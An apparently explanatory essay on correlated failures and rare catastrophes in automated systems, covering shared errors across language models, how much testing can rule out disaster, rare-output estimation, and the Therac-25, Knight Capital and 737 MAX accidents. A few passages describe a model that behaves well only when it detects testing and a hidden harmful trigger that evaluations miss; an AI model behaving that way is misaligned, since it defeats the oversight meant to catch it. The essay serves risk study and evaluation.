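If the operators err independently, ρ is 0 and the variance is nσ². One operator's bad year then tends to offset another's good one, and the total becomes steadier relative to its size as n grows. Even a slight correlation removes much of this steadiness. For a thousand operators, a ρ of 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large, so the total is only as steady as it would be with about 91 independent operators. If ρ is 1, the total for a thousand operators is no steadier relative to its size than the total for one.

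As with the stalled taxis, correlation between failures doesn't change the expected total harm unless losses compound or the correlation defeats a safeguard that would otherwise have worked.

A second system that checks the first is a safeguard of this kind. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the chance that two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂ both err as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two systems that each err 1% of the time would err together once in 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but about once in 326 if the correlation were 0.3.

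With three or more systems, the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. All three could still fail together a quarter of the time, or never.

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 paper by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, each working alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to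 enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output in more than 99.9% of tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 tests with joint failures, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

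Programs from the two universities failed together, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the failures. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they described to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact mathematics but can give wrong answers on a computer with limited precision when the angles are nearly equal. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small changes in working conditions would do little to prevent faults of this kind.

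The experiment used a single small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Using the same specification, they obtained 48 versions that passed the 200 tests, written by five coding systems in three programming languages. Across a million tests, versions failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many had made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

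Voting still reduced failures. Single versions failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. The worst single version failed more than 10,000 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the failures that occurred in only one version but left many of the shared ones.

### Language models make the same mistakes

An authority could try to protect itself by buying from several suppliers, but with language models this seems to help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Shared mistakes were more common between models from the same company, but also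 between more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) used another measure and also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Two systems can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated, if each system becomes accurate enough. Suppose each system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the correlation between their errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. They now fail together in 1.2% of cases instead of 3.7%. However, each system catches a smaller share of the other's errors, because the share it also makes rises from 37% to 61%.

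Gorbett and colleagues measured how much changing suppliers helps. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Improving each model's accuracy helped the pair more than using different families did.

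Adding more models runs into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that ten human judges give as much information as four to six independent ones, but he treats the human judges as interchangeable, so the estimate could miss mistakes that particular people share.

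In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a wrong answer that many models gave often won the vote.

The worst case for a panel of models is a question that every member gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 suppliers all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

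Some of this overlap occurs because models all tend to fail on hard questions, and because a wrong answer key makes every correct model look mistaken in the same way. But Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for a set of questions asking for rough numerical estimates. The models' errors on these questions had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme cases, and removing the suspect answers changed the errors by only about 5%.

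The errors of different models can also be only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of two leading models over 62 tasks. A buyer who wants systems that fail independently therefore has to measure how their errors correlate, because supplier names are a poor guide.

Most of these studies use questions with fixed answers, which are very different from driving or treating patients. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closest to a running process because it studied language models as market traders. Two strong models from different companies had more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. When the traders received misleading information, these synchronised errors distorted the market five to seven times as much as ordinary noise did.

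In theory, people can also end up worse off when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available to each of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in 2021, according to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026). It is less clear whether this usually happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which looks at uses such as hiring and lending, Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a single shared algorithm makes it more likely that every employer or lender turns the same person away.

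### Does expected harm already count the tail?

The machine's expected harm of 1,100 already includes the 1% chance of disaster, because expected harm adds up every possible failure, weighted by its probability. So none of this is an objection to judging operators by expected harm, as long as the authority knows how likely and how severe the rare failures are. In practice it has to guess, and a sensible-looking guess can be badly wrong.

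Suppose an authority is 90% confident that the yearly chance of disaster is one in 10,000, and gives the remaining 10% to engineers who expect a disaster once a decade. Under the first estimate, the machine's expected harm is 110. But the authority should average the two estimates, weighted by its confidence in each, which gives a yearly chance of about 1% and an expected harm of about 1,109. Nearly all of that harm comes from a view the authority thinks is probably wrong. The result also depends almost entirely on the 10%, which isn't based on any count of past failures.

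One loss of 100,000 is often worse than 100,000 losses of 1 because the large loss does further damage. It may bankrupt a company, fill every hospital in a city or destroy something irreplaceable. A careful authority would count this damage as part of the severity, so that expected harm includes it. It should also count losses that fall on outsiders. Wheatley and colleagues observe that insurers cap what they will pay for a nuclear accident and that taxpayers usually cover the rest, so an operator's own accounts can understate the cost of rare, very large accidents.

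Once the authority has counted all of that, it still has to make a value judgement. Suppose everyone agrees that the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5%, which makes the machine's expected harm 600, compared with 1,000 for human operators. An authority that counts the harm from a disaster double would score the machine at 1,100 and reject it. Some people would think that prudent, though if the units are deaths, keeping the human operators means accepting 400 more deaths a year on average to avoid a small chance of 100,000 at once.

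## How much testing does it take to rule out a rare catastrophe?

In the thousand-operator example, the choice between the people and the machine depended on whether the yearly chance of disaster was nearer 0.5% or 2%. The obvious way for an authority to measure that chance is to run the machine for a long time and count the disasters. A short calculation gives the length of the run.

### Three divided by the failure rate

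Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile, an hour or a decision, and that trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with confidence C, the authority needs enough trials that a machine with that rate would have a clean run with probability 1 − C at most. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

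n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n is about ln(1/(1 − C))/p. For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3, so the authority needs about 3/p trials without a failure. It needs about 4.6/p for 99% confidence and about 0.7/p for 50%.

An automated system would have to run for about 600 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 0.5%. At the same confidence level, ten years without a disaster would rule out only a yearly chance above 26%.

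Here, 95% confidence means that a machine with failure rate p would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular machine is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on prior confidence, the probability given to that claim before the results are counted.

### Deaths on the road and failures in the air

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing the injury rate takes far fewer miles, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would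 be enough.

A perfect record is a lot to ask, even of a very good fleet. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Each death during the test lengthens the distance needed to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1.09:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
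| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. Their hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that many, which would take 400 years. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, by the same kind of calculation it would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference would be expected to be statistically significant. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that such cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

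For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, 3/p is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of operation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict target is reasonable. Even if a system met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Those figures imply about 100 million flying hours for the whole fleet. Thirty such fleets would have to fly for their full 30 years without a failure before anyone could claim, from the record alone, that the system had met its target.

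### Why finding and fixing faults does not reach the target

Engineers fix each fault that appears during testing, and the gaps between failures usually get longer. Statistical models called reliability growth models use this trend to predict how reliable the corrected program will be, which might seem to reduce the amount of testing needed.

Littlewood and Strigini found that testing software and fixing its faults brings diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early on, which leaves a large number of faults that each appear very rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000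 years of running. Finding one of those faults takes a very long time, and removing it barely improves the program's reliability.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long the shortcut would take. They took failure data from six experimental programs and assumed, generously, that each program would keep improving at the same pace until its chance of failure on a ten-hour flight was one in a billion. Even then, the last fault that needed fixing would take at least 45,000 years to appear in the best of the six programs and 680,000 in the worst. Simply running 10,000 copies side by side would take an expected 114 years to produce one failure at the target rate.

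Their calculation has an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system took one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target would take only about 1.3 years. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight control system, which takes in new data ten or more times a second. Butler and Finelli thought the exception was of little use for the systems they cared about, partly because a tester must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

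Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for confirming such extreme reliability in complex software, whether through testing, good engineering practice or both. Neither paper claimed that the software was unsafe, since a system might meet the target without anyone being able to show it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

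Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They thought the number of trials now mattered less, because cheap, fast computers could run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Other doubts had become more important, such as whether the simulated environment was accurate and whether the method for judging each output could be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator cannot produce the fatal situation at all, a billion clean runs do not reduce that chance.

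Littlewood and Strigini also found that requirements had moved further beyond what testing could show. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called on, while the proposed successor design needed one in a billion. They disagreed with engineers who had concluded from the 1993 paper that asking for probabilities was a waste of effort, and with others who had concluded that regulators were right to certify aircraft software without them. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since this depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

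They argued that if an authority can't confirm that a system meets the target, it should choose openly between accepting limited confidence, setting a less strict target or keeping the system out of use. That choice depends on how much risk the authority finds acceptable, which more test results would not determine.

### Has Waymo now driven far enough?

RAND's figure of 275 million miles seemed out of reach when Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but it does not necessarily mean the question is almost settled.

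Waymo does not say so, and it publishes no separate result for deaths because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant one. Its count of about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone does not separate the two. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of RAND's figure, and the distance required rises with every death.

The 275 million mile figure is also based on the national death rate, which covers freeways, rural roads, motorcycles and heavy trucks, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets with almost no snow. Human crash rates vary so much from place to place that Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. It estimates that human drivers have 0.10 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. If the human death rate on Waymo's streets were 0.5 per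 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, compared with 150 million if the rate were 2.

The mismatch between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles affects deaths too, which makes RAND's benchmark somewhat harsh on Waymo.

A larger difficulty is that the record pools many versions of the software. Waymo points out that safety researchers often pool versions, or even manufacturers, and that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's effect so far, but not necessarily the safety of the latest release. If that release had driven 20 million miles without a death, its record alone would rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the national human rate.

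Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now, but the test used only crashes that humans had, so it could not include one that only a machine would have.

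### What more miles leave out

The 3/p rule assumes that the failure could happen in every trial. If the test conditions never include the trigger, the failure cannot occur however long the test runs, so the authority learns nothing about it from a clean run. For example, miles driven with working traffic lights would not have revealed how Waymo's cars behaved in the San Francisco power cut.

A larger fleet doesn't always help, because cars driving in the same region in the same year all meet the same regional events. If the trigger is something that happens to a region once a decade, such as a widespread power cut, a fleet of any size has to operate there for about 30 years to have a 95% chance of meeting it. Testing for these shared failures should therefore be measured in years, so 100 million miles driven in a region in one year count as one year of testing. Operating in several cities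 helps only if the events affect them separately.

The problem is worse for an AI system that can tell a test from real use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only in training. More tests of the same kind would then produce more good behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest constructing a distribution of inputs wide enough that every situation in real use has at least a small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. Nobody has shown how to do this for a large model.

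The system may also change after the test. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much less reliable it could make the program. To gain confidence that a correction has done no harm, engineers have to run the corrected program for a long time, so the count of test miles starts again. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs 55 weeks to cover 275 million miles. If engineers replace the software every few months, no version drives enough miles to support a claim about deaths on its own. Any such claim must also rely on data from earlier versions, and it depends on how much the engineers changed.

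### Testing dangerous situations more often

The mileage figures so far assume that testers meet each situation as often as drivers do. Testers can instead use importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations common in the test and then adjusts the results to account for their true frequency.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 such cases. The true rate is then one collision in 10 million trips, so a tester simulating ordinary trips would need 10 million of them, on average, to see one collision. Instead, the tester makes a pedestrian step out on half of all simulated trips. In 10,000 trips, a pedestrian steps out about 5,000 times and the car hits about five of them. Because pedestrians step out 5,000 times as often in the test as on the road, the tester counts each collision as 1/5,000 of a collision.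 The five collisions then add up to 0.001 of a collision in 10,000 trips, which matches the true rate of one in 10 million.

If a situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, each failure in that situation gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The weighted average equals the true failure rate in expectation, as long as the test can produce every situation in which the system fails.

The hard part is knowing which situations to make more common. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to decide when the simulated cars around a driverless car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of it. Most moments of driving contain no danger and are useless for training the network, so the researchers removed them. In one comparison, they discarded more than 99% of the recorded steps.

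Each test on a simulated two-lane highway was a 400-metre drive. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests but an average of only 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about one in 300 tests with the trained traffic, compared with roughly one in six million ordinary ones. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and, within the precision of the experiment, on the types and severity of crashes. The reduction in testing was similar at a busy simulated roundabout. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car around two test tracks while its software reacted to virtual traffic. Across their experiments, they report reductions of between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold.

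If the same 2,100-fold reduction in test miles applied to deaths, RAND's 275 million miles would fall to about 130,000. This is the best answer to the claim that testing can never produce enough trials. Engineers could also repeat the whole test after every software update, which no fleet could do on the road.

The method removes most of the extra testing that rare events require, but only for dangers in the simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues built that traffic from records of ordinary driving and treat it as representative of real roads. If the records contain no articulated buses, then p(x) for a crash with one is zero in the model, and no weighting can correct this. A wrong value of p(x) also produces a wrong result with a narrow margin of error, which makes the result look reliable. The authority still has to decide whether the simulator contains the right kinds of rare event.

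### Searching for rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling on language models. They chose words and word fragments that a small model outputs in response to random text at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

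Two of the methods searched for inputs that made the target output more likely and weighted the results. Two others measured the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to those signals, and estimated how often they would be extreme enough to produce the target output. The methods that searched were the most accurate, and the better of the other two also clearly beat random sampling.

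This method works only if the search finds an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. Similarly, a search might fail to find the secret trigger for a harmful behaviour, and the tester would then report a probability of zero.

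This also happens in much simpler cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted such results before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target, makes small random changes to them, and repeats. If one state in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An authority worried about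 catastrophe might sensibly prefer overestimates, even though they lead to more false alarms.

All of these experiments used models with one to four layers, artificial text and single-word outputs. The failures people worry about in AI agents involve long sequences of actions, and no one has yet checked an estimate for a one-in-a-billion failure of this kind against its measured true rate.

### Forecasting from the worst results

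Testers can also learn from near misses. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single test will probably record a success, but the request is much closer to causing a failure than one the model always refuses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They rank the queries and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer queries.

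The risk can grow quickly with the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a score of −2, which means a failure probability of 0.06%, and the worst in 1,000 has a score of −1.5, or 1.1%. The line rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in queries, so it predicts a score of −0.5 for the worst query in 100,000, which would produce the harmful response 19% of the time. A tester who asked each of 1,000 queries once might well have seen no failure.

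Risk can also build up even when no single query is likely to cause harm. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. When the forecasts were about misuse, 86% gave a probability within a factor of ten of the true one. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler statistical method. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these misses involved probabilities so small that even a huge ratio makes little practical difference.

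The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. People trying to defeat a model's safeguards break this assumption by changing their queries when the first ones fail. The researchers also tested the method only on deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test, while a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. They expect the line to fit larger deployments too, but have not shown that it does.

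*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a realistic case in which extrapolating from the highest scores underestimated the risk. Using real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They identify two assumptions that can fail. The highest scores may not continue in a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest. In the second case, no method of extrapolating from the common prompts will help.

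They address this by changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They use the small set to forecast the worst results in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model just to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Their method cut it by a factor of 14 for a simulated agent that had to avoid traps, and by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts, where they used a version that changes the model as little as possible.

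A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out the safeguard against this in the password game and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a task's risk score, and under this method the highest chance of a leak fell sharply. They also checked whether the model had just learned to leak later in its reply, where the score would miss it. In 8,064 sampled replies, the untrained model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did.

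The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and most of the tasks were artificial. The training also needs examples of the rare, dangerous kind of task. It can teach a model to fail predictably on kinds of attack the developers already know about, but it gives no assurance about kinds absent from both the training and the test.

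## What happened when one rare automated failure did most of the harm?

Accident reports show what testing has missed. Most of the systems below had worked for months or years before a rare fault did serious harm or came close to it. The same five questions apply to each case: what the system's routine record was, what triggered the failure, how much of the system's total harm the failure caused, what testing had shown, and whether someone who examined the logic would have found the fault.

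### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. No official body investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

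Some of the machines had run since 1983, apparently without incident. The one at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. By the 3/p rule, 500 patients without an overdose rule out only overdose rates above about one in 170 patients.

The danger came from the machine's two modes. In electron mode it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed a current about 100 times as strong, because the beam had to pass through a metal target and a filter that absorbed much of its energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in its path, the patient received nearly all of it. On an older model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical locks prevented this. AECL left many of these safeguards off the Therac-25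 and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, a technician in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. During those seconds the program was setting the machine's magnets, and it checked for changes only at the start. One part of the program therefore moved the turntable to the electron position, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

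The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. He probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The radiation overwhelmed the machine's sensors, so the display showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. Pauses were routine on these machines, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days. The technician pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up to find help. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same technician made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

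The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault. During setup, the program added one to a counter on every pass and skipped the turntable check whenever the counter was zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. A technician pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

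Three of the six patients died from the overdose or its complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. The other three had serious radiation injuries. These six cases make up nearly all the harm on record, but the record may be incomplete. At a meeting in 1986, clinics described problems that made the machine deliver 10% to 30% less radiation than prescribed. If underdoses allowed some tumours to grow back, the resulting deaths would have looked like ordinary cancer deaths, so nobody can say what share of the machine's total harm came from the overdoses.

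AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would rule out only failures that happen more often than about once in 900 hours. Yet in its 1983 safety analysis, the company gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number, and the analysis left out programming errors.

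More hours of the same testing might not have exposed the Tyler fault, because it appeared only when someone edited a prescription quickly. The risk therefore grew as technicians became faster with practice. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, who had needed practice to reproduce it himself, told them to type faster.

The Therac-20 had the same fault in its software. At the University of Chicago, students training on one sometimes blew its fuses three times a week with their unusual ways of editing. A physicist there eventually traced the blown fuses to the bug that had caused the Tyler overdoses. The bug never hurt anyone on the Therac-20, because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

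Reading the program might not have prevented the accidents. Once investigators knew what to look for, AECL could fix the Yakima fault by changing how the program set a single variable. But when an outside consultant later inspected the code that controlled the beam's spread and energy, he found no path to a failure, yet could not express much confidence in the code because it was complex and his time was limited. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks for both functions. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote in 1987 that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail.

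People who looked at the overall design without reading the code did better. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, the clinic hired a consultant, who recommended in September 1985 that a device separate from the computer check the turntable's position. A Canadian regulator asked AECL for such a device that November. AECL did not install one at the time, and four of the six overdoses came afterwards.

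AECL also handled reports of injuries badly. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital, which suspected an earlier overdose, that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had known about the one in Hamilton for seven months. AECL had also claimed that a change to a switch made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and Yakima's physicist later cited this claim as a reason the staff had not suspected the machine. Leveson and Turner reject any single cause, but much of their criticism is of management: it had no procedure for following up reports, trusted software too much, and removed the interlocks. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

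### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a large American share-trading firm. In 2011 and 2012 it handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. At least 1% of the market's trading went through one of its programs, SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 SMARS lost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

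SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was filled, but it was not started for another seven years.

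In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. To turn the code on, Knight reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the firm's eight SMARS servers but missed the last one. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg.

Over about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Knight lost more than $2 million per customer order. This pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and Knight merged with a competitor the year after the loss.

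The SEC gives a figure for one other loss from an automated error at Knight: nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The August 2012 loss makes up more than 98% of the two combined. Its share of all such losses must be a little lower, because the SEC also mentions erroneous trades at another time without giving their cost.

Someone could have found this fault without a deep understanding of the program, by comparing the files on the eight servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. A test of Power Peg in 2005 could also have prevented it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

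Knight could have limited the loss without finding the fault. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not set up its systems to block further orders when the account exceeded it. Knight also did not automatically compare the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, and it had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the program while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

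Most of this was bad management. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### One sensor and 346 deaths

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months without a fatal accident. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157. No other MAX accident had killed anyone by then, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

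The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. Before both crashes, that sensor gave readings that were far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

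The software did what its designers had specified, so testing it against the specification would have found no error. The mistake was in the specification, which let one sensor control something so dangerous.

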